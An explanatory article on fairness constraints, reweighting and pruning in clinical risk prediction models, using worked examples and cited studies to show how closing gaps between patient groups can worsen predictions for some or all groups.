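# Pruning and reweighting for fairness in clinical risk prediction, and the cost to the worst-off patient group

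## Risk models, patient groups and what "without a cost" means

A clinical risk model estimates a patient's probability of a medical outcome, or assigns a diagnosis, to inform care. SCORE2, used by health services in Europe, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Other models warn intensive care staff of circulatory failure, or sort images of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Many clinical risk models predict better for some patients than for others. Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, cite Dutch analyses in which SCORE2 underperformed for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, show that a skin-cancer classifier's AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, differed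 by 13% between younger and older patients.

Developers often respond with a group fairness constraint, which requires some statistic of the model's predictions to be equal, or nearly equal, across patient groups. The constraint limits how much the statistic can differ between groups, but doesn't set how good or bad it must be. A developer can satisfy it by improving predictions for the worse-served group (levelling up), or by worsening them for the better-served group without helping anyone (levelling down). A claim that a model became fair "without a cost" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which patients count as worst off, which statistic is used, and what the model is compared with.

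### From a probability to a decision

A developer trains a risk model on records of past patients, each pairing the patient's features (age, laboratory results, the pixels of an image) with a known outcome. The model is a formula with adjustable parameters, and training searches for the parameter values that minimize the total loss, where loss is a penalty for a bad prediction. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who died adds 0.11 to the total if the predicted risk of death was 90%, and 2.30 if it was 10%.

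Pooled training, the ordinary practice, gives every patient equal weight in the total loss, whichever group they belong to. This is called empirical risk minimisation. A small group adds little to that total, so if its members' illnesses look different in the data, the model's parameters will mostly suit everyone else. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, trained a model this way on the records of 212,140 adult inpatients at Stanford to predict at admission who would die in hospital.

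A hospital that uses a risk model needs a threshold, the predicted risk at which it acts. The intensive care model that Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) examined in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* makes a new prediction every five minutes and triggers a warning when the predicted risk of circulatory failure in the next 12 hours passes the threshold. The threshold is set low when missing a case is dangerous. For example, *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* used a threshold of 5%, which put roughly three quarters of the patients above it. Lowering a threshold can only add to the cases that the model finds and to the people whom the hospital treats needlessly.

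### One model and forty patients

This invented example has forty patients, twenty in each of two groups, and a model that gives each patient a risk of either 20% or 60%. The hospital treats anyone with a risk of 50% or above. A "case" is a patient who has the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 20%, untreated | 10 patients, 2 cases | 15 patients, 3 cases |
| Predicted risk 60%, treated | 10 patients, 6 cases | 5 patients, 3 cases |
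| Prevalence | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| False negative rate | 2 of 8 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Share treated | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Wrong decisions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the outcome. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a patient.

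Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, and here it is perfect. In both groups, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease, as do 60% of those with a predicted risk of 60%.

AUC is the probability that a random case receives a higher score than a random non-case, counting ties as half. Group A has 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of a case and a non-case. The case scores higher in 48 of them and 40 are ties, which gives (48 + 20) / 96 = 0.71. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance. AUC involves no threshold, so a model can have a high AUC and still miss most cases at the threshold a hospital uses.

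Three group fairness constraints recur in the medical literature. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction, which the example violates because the hospital treats half of group A and a quarter of group B. Equal opportunity requires the model to find the same share of true cases in each group, but it finds 75% in A and 50% in B. Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, and both differ in the example. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who defined equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, it can rule out a perfect model. A perfect classifier would treat eight patients in A and six in B, which satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Second, demographic parity can hold even when the model chooses badly in one group.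 If the hospital treated five more patients from group B, picked at random from the fifteen with low scores, half of each group would receive treatment, but on average only one of the five would have the disease. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, warn that if kidney failure is more common among the Black patients in a dataset, equalising positive predictions may reduce the number of Black patients whom the model flags.

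The example also shows that fairness criteria can conflict. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the error rates differ. When prevalence differs between groups and the model is imperfect, calibration within each group and equalized odds generally cannot both hold, so a developer has to choose between them.

### Who is worst off

"Worst-off subgroup" can mean at least three things, and they don't all pick out the same group among the forty patients. If it means the group with the largest model error, it is group A, where 30% of the decisions are wrong. If it means the group with the most missed cases, it is group B, where the model misses three of six. If it means the group in the worst health, it is A again, where the disease is more common. The first answer also depends on how error is measured, because the model has a worse AUC on B.

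In real data too, different metrics single out different groups. Among the racial and ethnic groups in the hospital-death model of Pfohl and colleagues, White patients had the lowest AUC (0.80, though the confidence intervals overlapped), Black patients had notably poor calibration, and patients recorded as "other" died most often, at 2.9%. With few exceptions, average loss rose with the death rate, and ranking the groups by loss gave an order essentially unrelated to their order by AUC or calibration. An outcome that occurs in 4% of a group leaves more uncertainty than one that occurs in 0.7%, so the first group's loss is higher even if the model ranks its members well. A training method that protects the group with the highest loss therefore tends to protect the group with the highest prevalence, whether or not the model serves that group badly.

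The group with the larger share of missed cases may also not be the one whose health suffers most. The model of Hoche and colleagues detected a smaller share of circulatory failures in patients under 65 than in older patients. The researchers judged this acceptable in principle, since younger patients face less risk of a major adverse outcome when the model errs.

A developer cannot infer the worst-served group from social disadvantage. In *FairPrune*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) trained a skin-disease classifier and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The score was 0.546 for patients with dark skin and 0.473 for patients with light skin, so their method aimed to protect patients with light skin.

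A model's statistics may not show which group is in the worst health if the outcome in the records is a poor stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for extra help. At a given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and less money was spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care. Remedying the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the predictions only against cost could have missed the problem.

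### Three standards for "no cost"

The natural comparison is the pooled model that the developer would otherwise have used. Against it, "no cost" can mean three things:

- the worst-off standard: the worst-off group does no worse than under pooled training;
- the every-group standard: no group does worse;
- the average standard: performance over all patients together does not fall.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, write the every-group standard as R_a(new model) ≤ R_a(pooled model) for each group *a*, where R_a is the average loss over the patients in that group. They sort fairness methods by how each group's accuracy changes. A method achieves fairness "without harm" if both groups gain, "by compromising" if the better-served group loses while the worse-served group gains, and "by harming both groups" if neither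 gains. A compromise meets the worst-off standard but not the every-group standard.

A model that meets the every-group standard on average loss also meets the other two, because overall loss is the average of the group losses weighted by group size. A model that meets the other two may still fail the every-group standard. With AUC, a model can meet the every-group standard and still fail on overall performance, because overall AUC also compares cases in one group with non-cases in another, and the group AUCs leave those pairs out.

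The standards disagree only narrowly about the intensive care model. Hoche and colleagues found that it caught only 48% of circulatory failures in neurological patients, because the definition of failure relied on a blood-pressure cut-off that did not suit them. Correcting the definition raised the figure to 63%, and performance for respiratory patients fell slightly. The change had no cost by the worst-off standard and a small cost by the every-group standard.

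The standards disagree more widely in a simulation by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), *Reweighting is not Harmless*, in which patients' outcomes were accurately recorded. In one set-up, disease prevalence was 13.5% in a minority group and 10% in the majority. Reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the average standard held for practical purposes. But the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, so the every-group standard failed. Whether the worst-off standard held depends on which group counts as worst off. The majority began with the higher false negative rate, about 41%, and it fell by about two points. The standard therefore held if the worst-off group is the one with the larger share of missed cases, but failed if it is the one where the disease is more common.

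The average standard is the weakest protection in practice. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care, and reweighting looked favourable on accuracy and AUC. But at the working threshold, the reweighted model found a median of only about 15% to 45% of the deaths, depending on the ethnic group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the ordinary model and the other methods. Because only about one stay in nine ended in death, a model could miss most deaths and still be accurate on average.

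Some developers make a weaker promise, which is to do no unnecessary harm. The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no group's error can fall without another group's rising. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) treats any model on that frontier as doing no unnecessary harm, and defines the fair choice as the frontier model with the smallest error for its worst-served group. That model may still leave some group worse off than pooled training did. *Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) explains why exact equality sometimes requires harm. If an outcome is inherently harder to predict in one group, even unlimited data will not equalise the errors, so the only way to equalise them is to add error for the group that is easier to predict.

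### Reweighting, and three things to prune

Reweighting changes pooled training only by multiplying each patient's loss by a weight before the losses are added up. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the sum as entering the patient's record twice, and a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting it. The result depends on which patients get the large weights. They may belong to a small group, a group with high loss, or, as in the simulations of Ionescu and colleagues, particular combinations of group and outcome.

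"Pruning" can mean removing any of three different things. Network pruning deletes parameters or units from a trained neural network. Wu and colleagues deleted 35% of the parameters of one skin-disease classifier, choosing those that mattered more to the better-served group than to the other. The pruned network does not need a patient's group as an input to make a prediction.

Data pruning deletes records from the training set. Noman and colleagues first trained a network on all 17,883 intensive care stays. They then refitted its last layers on a pruned set, in which each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance kept only as many records as the smallest combination had.

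Selective deployment leaves the model unchanged but stops using it for a patient group. Hoche and colleagues recommend this, or dropping the model altogether, when fairness cannot be achieved without pushing performance below the standard of care. The excluded patients then get no predictions, so they have no new error to compare with the pooled model's, and the relevant question is how they fare under care without the model.

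Much of the work on network pruning uses skin images, while much of the evidence on reweighting and related methods comes from hospital records, as in the studies of deaths at Stanford and in intensive care. For pruning, Wu and colleagues used Fitzpatrick-17k, with 16,577 images of 114 skin conditions, and ISIC 2019, with 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories. *Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) uses the same two datasets, and *Enhancing Fairness in Skin Lesion Classification for Medical Diagnosis Using Prune Learning* (2025) also concerns dermatology.

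Because of this difference, a result in one field is only limited evidence about the other. A classifier that picks one of 114 skin conditions has no single treatment threshold to adjust, and its developers report F1 scores, while the hospital studies report loss, AUC and calibration. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues makes the two fields slightly easier to compare because it tests resampling, a method closely related to reweighting, on two collections of skin images.

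## How a fairness constraint can be met by making predictions worse

Developers often impose a group fairness constraint by adding a term to the training objective. Where pooled training minimises the average loss alone, training with a fairness penalty minimises

average loss + λ × R

where R is a number that equals zero when the groups' predictions meet the constraint and grows with the difference between them. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the price of that difference. At λ = 0 the developer gets the pooled model, and as λ rises, training accepts more loss in return for a smaller gap.

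*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) contains a typical penalty for equalized odds. Among patients who have the disease, the training software computes each group's average predicted probability and adds the variance of those averages to the loss. It does the same for patients without the disease. If the average for true cases is 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B, the variance is 0.01. It falls to zero if B's average rises to 0.7, if A's drops to 0.5, or if the two meet at 0.6, so the penalty does not determine which group's average moves.

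The choice therefore depends on the other term, the average loss, which favours the route with the lowest loss over all patients. Lowering the scores of A's sick patients requires no information, but raising the scores of B's sick patients without also raising those of its healthy patients requires information that distinguishes the two, which the data may not contain.

### One gap, closed three ways

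A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 100 patients in each group have a disease. Its model finds 80 of the cases in group A, with 80 false alarms, and 60 in group B, with 60 false alarms. The hospital can set a separate threshold for each group. Because the model ranks patients by risk more accurately in group A, finding a given number of cases produces fewer false alarms there than in group B.

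| | Cases found, A and B | Change in cases found | False alarms, A and B | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 and 60 | | 80 and 60 | |
| Equal at 60 | 60 and 60 | A loses 20 | 30 and 60 | 50 fewer |
| Equal at 70 | 70 and 70 | A loses 10, B gains 10 | 50 and 120 | 30 more |
| Equal at 80 | 80 and 80 | B gains 20 | 80 and 240 | 180 more |

All three changes satisfy equal opportunity, and a developer could truthfully report for each that the gap in false negative rates fell from 20 percentage points to zero. Equality at 60 is levelling down, because 20 more sick people in group A go untreated and nobody in group B is better off. This is the core of the moral objection to it. With equality at 70, the total number of cases found stays at 140, but ten fewer are in group A and ten more are in group B. Equality at 80 is levelling up if the measure is missed cases,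 but 180 more healthy people in group B receive a treatment they do not need, nine for every additional case found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the treatment is.

A better model for group B that found 80 cases with only 80 false alarms would close the gap without any of these drawbacks. The hospital would need new measurements, more records or a better algorithm to get such a model, because changing the thresholds can't produce one.

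### Why equalized odds holds one group to the other's curve

Finding 60 cases in each group does not satisfy equalized odds, because the hospital still raises 30 false alarms among group A's 900 healthy patients and 60 among group B's. The model for group B cannot find 60 cases with only 30 false alarms, so the hospital must raise 30 more false alarms in group A.

The hospital can also meet the constraint by returning to the original thresholds and ignoring a random quarter of group A's positive results. It then finds 60 of A's cases and raises 60 false alarms, the same as in group B. Compared with the starting point, the hospital misses 20 more of A's cases, and B gains nothing. Group A also has 30 more false alarms than it would if the hospital had raised A's threshold until it found 60 cases.

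The general argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of cases found against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. A better model has a higher curve. Hardt and colleagues showed that a hospital with a finished risk score can reach any point on a group's curve by choosing a threshold, and any point between the curve and the diagonal of random guessing by choosing at random between two thresholds. This mixing can also fill in dents in the curve, but the hospital cannot otherwise reach a point above it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie on or below both curves, so the hospital can do no better than the lower curve at each false positive rate. If the curves cross, each group loses accuracy in the range where its own curve is higher. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) also concludes that the adjusted predictor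 performs no better than the weakest group and often worse.

Under equalized odds, a poor model for one group limits what the decision maker can do with every group. Hardt and colleagues regarded this as a virtue because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on the group for which the model predicts poorly. In their main example, credit scoring, the lender loses money until it collects that data. In a hospital, the patients whose disease goes undetected bear much of the loss, and they cannot improve the model.

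Economic models also cast doubt on the incentive. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) analyses a market in which physicians represent their patients but also earn reimbursement for using AI. In this model, a rule requiring equal accuracy can harm disadvantaged patients by distorting physicians' decisions about when to use the algorithm, even when the two groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm. The paper also cites a 2022 analysis by Fu and colleagues in which firms respond to a parity requirement by investing less in learning, which can leave every group worse off. These results are theoretical and show only that the incentive can go either way.

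The argument about overlapping curves applies to a score that already exists. A developer who trains a new model can change the curves themselves.

### The frontier of group errors

Each model that a developer could train can be plotted as a point, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. A point that is both lower and further left than another is better for both groups, and the Pareto frontier is the lower-left edge of the set of points. The table lists five invented models for a population in which 80% of patients belong to group A.

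| Model | A's error | B's error | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 12% | 21% | 9 points | 13.8% |
| Pooled | 9% | 20% | 11 points | 11.2% |
| Middle | 11% | 16% | 5 points | 12.0% |
| Equal | 14% | 14% | 0 | 14.0% |
| Levelled | 17% | 17% | 0 | 17.0% |

A hospital that uses Old can require a gap of no more than five points without harming either group. Switching to Middle lowers both groups' errors, because Old is not on the frontier. For a hospital that uses Pooled, switching to Middle cuts B's error by four points but raises A's by two, and every other model that helps one group also hurts the other. So a constraint can be met without raising either group's error only if the starting model is off the frontier.

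Pooled training usually ends on the frontier, at least for the patients in the training data. If another model had a lower loss in one group and no higher loss in the other, its average loss would be lower too, and pooled training would have selected it. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, show more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising any fixed weighted sum of the group losses produces a model on the frontier. It may still be possible to improve on the pooled model for one group without harming the other, because training stopped short of the minimum or because the model behaves differently on new patients. The loss or the recorded outcome may also poorly reflect what the hospital cares about, or the developer may obtain new information that makes better models possible.

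The commercial algorithm predicted the cost of care, which is a poor proxy for illness. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) compared it with candidate algorithms built by linear regression, by a variant of regression that drops weak predictors, and by random forest, which averages many decision trees. All three appeared to raise accuracy for both Black and White patients while narrowing the difference between them. The hospital's algorithm was therefore off the fairness-accuracy frontier, meaning it could be made fairer without reducing accuracy for either group.

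The table also shows when a penalty turns into levelling down. Suppose R is simply B's error minus A's. The objective is then

0.8 × A's error + 0.2 × B's error + λ × (B's error − A's error)

which rearranges to

(0.8 − λ) × A's error + (0.2 + λ) × B's error.

For small λ, the penalty only shifts weight from group A to group B. At λ = 0.3 the groups have equal weight and training selects Middle. At λ = 0.5 it selects Equal, which cuts B's error by six points compared with Pooled and raises A's by five. Both weights are still positive, so the model is on the frontier. Above λ = 0.8, A's weight is negative, so every additional error in group A improves the objective.

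Whether a developer needs a λ that large depends on the data. If B's illness is hard to predict and no model can bring B's error below 16%, Equal is impossible and Levelled is the only model in the table without a gap. At λ = 1.2, Middle scores 12 + 1.2 × 5 = 18 and Levelled scores 17, so training selects Levelled, even though Middle is better for both groups. Group B's error is still lower than under pooled training (17% against 20%), so comparing Levelled only with the pooled model would not show that a better model was available.

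Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, call a model's inputs group-balanced if the best model for each group has a lower error in that group than in the other, and group-skewed otherwise. With group-balanced inputs, the Pareto frontier runs from a point that favours one group to a point that favours the other, and equal error lies somewhere between them. Concern for fairness can then never justify raising both groups' errors. With group-skewed inputs, equal error lies beyond the end of the frontier, so fairness can sometimes justify raising both errors if the designer cares enough about the gap between them. Liang and colleagues suggest that skew may arise when hospitals record the same measurements more accurately for high-income patients than for low-income patients.

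If the model can use group membership as an input, the developer can set each group's error separately, and the best model gives each group its own minimum, say 8% for A and 13% for B. Because B's error cannot go below 13%, equalizing the two means raising A's to 13%. In the objective above, the penalty has no effect when λ is below 0.8, and above 0.8 training raises A's error to 13% without reducing B's. Liang and colleagues prove that access to group identity must reduce the error of the worse-off group, whatever balance the designer chooses between fairness and accuracy.

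Leaving group membership out of a model can hurt patients in every group. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in a US health survey, with and without race and ethnicity as inputs. They assumed screening was worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Without race and ethnicity, the model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have been screened when they could expect it to do more harm than good.

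A fairness penalty does not have to treat groups symmetrically. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares a penalty on the gap between groups with a penalty on the worst group's loss. In its setting, an institution accepts or rejects applicants using a separate threshold for each group. A heavier gap penalty can lead the institution to accept fewer people from the advantaged group. A heavier worst-group penalty never lowers either group's acceptance rate, because making outcomes worse for the better-off group does not reduce that penalty. Worst-case training uses the same idea.

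### Calibration against equal error rates

A short calculation shows why calibration and equalized odds conflict when the disease is more common in one group, even for a developer with unlimited data. Let p be a group's prevalence, m₁ the average predicted risk among its cases and m₀ the average among its non-cases. If the model is calibrated, the average predicted risk over the whole group equals the prevalence:

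p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, or equivalently m₀ = p × (1 − m₁ + m₀).

If the model also satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, both groups have the same m₁ and the same m₀. If their prevalences differ, the equation can hold for both only if m₀ is 0 and m₁ is 1, which means the model predicts perfectly.

Suppose an imperfect model gives patients with the disease an average predicted risk of 60%, and patients without it an average of 20%, in each of two groups. In a group where a third of patients have the disease, the average prediction is 33%, which matches the true rate. In a group where 10% have it, the average prediction is 24%, more than twice the true rate, and doctors who rely on the predictions would overtreat that group.

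A hospital can keep calibrated scores and still equalise one error rate by using different thresholds for different groups, but it then treats patients with the same risk differently. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculated this for diabetes screening, using the model that included race. Under a single threshold of 1.5%, the false negative rate was 1.7% for White patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%. Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would then miss a screening expected to help them, and White patients with a risk between 0.9% and 1.5% would receive one expected to hurt them.

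Asian patients had the lower false negative rate largely because more of them were at high risk. About 93% were above the 1.5% threshold, compared with 76% of White patients. The constraint therefore reduced screening in the group that needed it more, without improving the health of the other group. Equalising the share of patients screened would have had a similar effect, with thresholds of about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

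### What penalties did to hospital predictions in 2020

Levelling down is possible, as shown above, and Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured how often penalties lead to it in medical records in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used American data on 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8,074,571 from an insurance claims database, and 26,170 from the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The outcomes included death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, and readmission within 30 days. The group attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

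For each combination, the researchers trained neural networks with six penalties, two for each of three fairness criteria (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds). For each criterion, one penalty compared the groups' average predictions and the other compared the whole distributions of their predictions. They tested each penalty at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10.

The researchers reported "nearly-universal degradation of multiple performance metrics within groups". With few exceptions, a heavier penalty for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily lowered performance in every group, including the groups that the pooled model already served worst. Calibration within groups usually worsened too. In the readmission model for Stanford patients, the strongest equal opportunity penalty across age groups also brought those groups close to demographic parity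 (the violation fell from 0.041 to 0.0010), but every age group suffered a major loss of AUC. Some penalties didn't even reduce the violation they targeted. The strongest equal opportunity penalty between men and women left a larger violation (0.0069) than training without a penalty (0.0056).

The best-known exception concerns Black patients in the same readmission model. Without a penalty, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and between 0.77 and 0.80 for the other groups. A demographic parity penalty at λ = 3.6 raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69. This is levelling up for the group with the lowest AUC, but the evidence is thin because the test set included roughly 45 readmissions of Black patients. The Stanford data included 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8% were readmitted within 30 days, and the researchers set aside about a tenth of these patients for testing.

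The study may also overstate how much fairness constraints generally reduce performance. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah noted that a penalty could produce worse trade-offs than methods that impose the constraint directly. They also kept the network settings chosen for the unpenalised model, which gives that model an advantage. Their networks date from 2020 and learned from coded records, so their results cannot be used to estimate how well current models perform. Still, their finding that gaps between groups can close while every group's performance falls is the clearest demonstration in clinical data that a smaller gap is not evidence of a better model for any group.

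### Penalties in 2026

Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which combine the inputs into a single weighted score, to predict employment from three samples of US census data, with men and women as the groups. They added an individual fairness penalty, which concerns differences between individual people's predictions, and raised its weight step by step. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the Pareto frontier of group losses, so another model would have had a lower loss for at least one group and a higher loss for neither.

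This fits the algebra above, where a penalty on the gap in group losses amounts to changing the groups' weights, and the model stays on the frontier as long as those weights stay positive. A penalty on some other statistic is not equivalent to reweighting. Tanji and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the group weights directly, searching along the frontier for the model that least violates the chosen fairness criterion. Across 102 census samples, their method reduced average unfairness to 0.295, from 0.343 with equal group weights, and average accuracy was almost unchanged (76.3% against 76.4%).

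The guarantee rules out needlessly worse predictions, but one group may still get worse predictions than under pooled training. The theory behind the search also assumes a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, like that of logistic regression, which deep networks for medical images lack. The guarantee also fails if the weights depend on the patient's outcome as well as group, as they do in many reweighting schemes.

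*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty so that it no longer rewards levelling down. In each small batch of training images, the method finds the demographic group whose diseased images have the lowest average predicted probability, since that group is most at risk of missed cases. It adds a penalty if the group's lowest-scoring diseased images do not score above the highest-scoring healthy images across all groups. A second penalty does the reverse for the group whose healthy images have the highest average predicted probability. The penalties fall only when the model separates sick from healthy better, so lowering the scores of sick patients in the best-served group cannot reduce them.

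Tests of the method used 3,300 retinal images for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions, with age, race and sex as attributes. The disparity measure uses ratios of the worst group's rates to the best group's, and 0 means no disparity. Disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on the retinal images and from 0.254 to 0.127 on the X-rays, while AUC fell by 0.006 and 0.007 respectively. Five rival methods reduced AUC by 0.008 to 0.061 on the retinal images and by 0.008 to 0.022 on the X-rays, and all left larger disparities.

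Kurian and colleagues report improvement without harming one group to help another. However, their main figures are ratios between groups and AUC over all patients, and a ratio can improve because the best group got worse. In the example with 100 cases in each group, the ratio of cases found is 60/80, or 0.75, and reducing the number found to 60 in both groups raises it to 1. The design of the penalty and the small loss of AUC make such a large decline unlikely here. Comparing each group's error rates before and after training would show whether any group got worse.

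The opposite mistake is also possible, because a gap can widen without anyone losing a diagnosis. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and tested it on 1,000 images, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. They then retrained it with equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia in every batch. They also added a second output, trained to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features, while training the network to make that prediction fail.

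| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 250 | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 |

The gap between men and women in the share of cases found rose from 0.020 to 0.056, so the retrained network is less fair by the equal opportunity criterion. But among women it found one more case and raised four fewer false alarms, and its AUC improved. Among men it found ten more cases and raised eight more false alarms. If a developer had to restore the original gap by raising the threshold for men, the network would miss nine of the men's cases it now finds, and no woman would benefit.

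The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the widened gap runs from −0.006 to 0.122, so chance may explain much of the change. Haupt and colleagues also chose a new threshold for the retrained network, so the counts reflect changes in both ranking and threshold. Half of the test patients had pneumonia, far more than in ordinary practice, where false alarms would weigh more heavily. The researchers concluded that whether the retrained network is fairer depends on the hospital's main aim, which could be to avoid missed cases, as in screening, or to avoid needless scans and antibiotics.

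### Gaps that no constraint removes

A fairness constraint acts on a model's outputs, so it cannot fix what made the predictions worse for one group. Sometimes the cause is too few examples. In 2020, *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* showed that chest X-ray classifiers trained only on men performed consistently worse on women, and those trained only on women performed consistently worse on men, across three network designs and two datasets. The remedy in that case is to collect more images, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* offers a way to decide which ones. The developer uses a pilot set of 1,024 X-rays, half from Black and half from White patients, to estimate how hard each diagnosis is to learn in each group, then collects more images from both groups or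 concentrates on one, up to a total of 30,000.

More data will not help if the measurement contains less information about one group. Haupt and colleagues mapped which parts of each X-ray most influenced their original network. On average, 64.7% of that influence lay inside the lungs for men and 60.8% for women, and the share was lowest, 42.0%, in women whom the network wrongly flagged. Breast shadows or other soft tissue might account for this, but the researchers did not test that explanation, and such maps are imprecise. If soft tissue is the cause, a constraint on error rates could only change how the network handles the women's images or worsen the results for men, because it could not make the images clearer.

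Biased outcome records are harder to detect, because a model can satisfy the constraint on the recorded data. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors recorded all the cases in group A but only 60 in group B. A model that finds 80% of recorded cases in both groups satisfies equal opportunity on those records, but it finds 80 sick people in group A and may find as few as 48 in group B. The unsuitable blood-pressure cut-off in the intensive care model was a related fault.

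Hardt and colleagues proved that fairness statistics alone cannot identify the cause of a gap. They constructed two hypothetical loan-repayment scenarios. In one, the best possible score includes a term for group membership or for a proxy such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. The relationship between score, group and outcome is identical in both scenarios, so any criterion that uses only those three quantities gives the same result. Equalized odds would therefore require the same correction whether the score relied on a proxy for group membership or on a genuine cause of risk.

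## Reweighting records so that group and outcome are unrelated

A developer can also pursue equal predictions without adding a penalty to the training objective, by changing how much each patient's record counts in it. The best-known scheme is the one that Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, called reweighing. Each record gets the weight

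P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

where each P is a share of the training records. The top of the fraction is the share of records that would combine this group with this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually does. A combination that is more common than expected gets a weight below 1, and a rarer one gets a weight above 1. In the weighted data, knowing a patient's group reveals nothing about the outcome.

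Their worked example has ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, which is 60% of all applicants. An accepted woman gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, a rejected woman 0.67, an accepted man 0.75, and the only rejected man 2. After weighting, the acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

Kamiran and Calders mainly had hiring and lending in mind, where a positive outcome is a benefit and a difference between groups may reflect discrimination. In their one medical example, interviewers in one region diagnose anxiety more readily than interviewers elsewhere, so the recorded difference between regions is not a difference in illness. They therefore looked for the most accurate classifier that gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions (demographic parity). In a clinical risk model, however, the positive outcome is usually a disease,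 and one group may really have more of it.

They also proved how much accuracy is lost by equalizing treatment rates if the recorded difference in prevalence is real. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients from a minority with a prevalence of 13.5% and 8,000 from a majority with a prevalence of 10%. With a perfect classifier, it would treat all the sick patients and no one else. If it must treat equal shares of both groups without changing the total number of treatments, it makes the fewest errors by leaving 56 sick minority patients untreated and treating 56 healthy majority patients instead.

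Overall prevalence in this population is 10.7%, and the formula gives these weights:

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, with the disease | 270 | 0.79 | 214 |
| Minority, without it | 1,730 | 1.03 | 1,786 |
| Majority, with the disease | 800 | 1.07 | 856 |
| Majority, without it | 7,200 | 0.99 | 7,144 |

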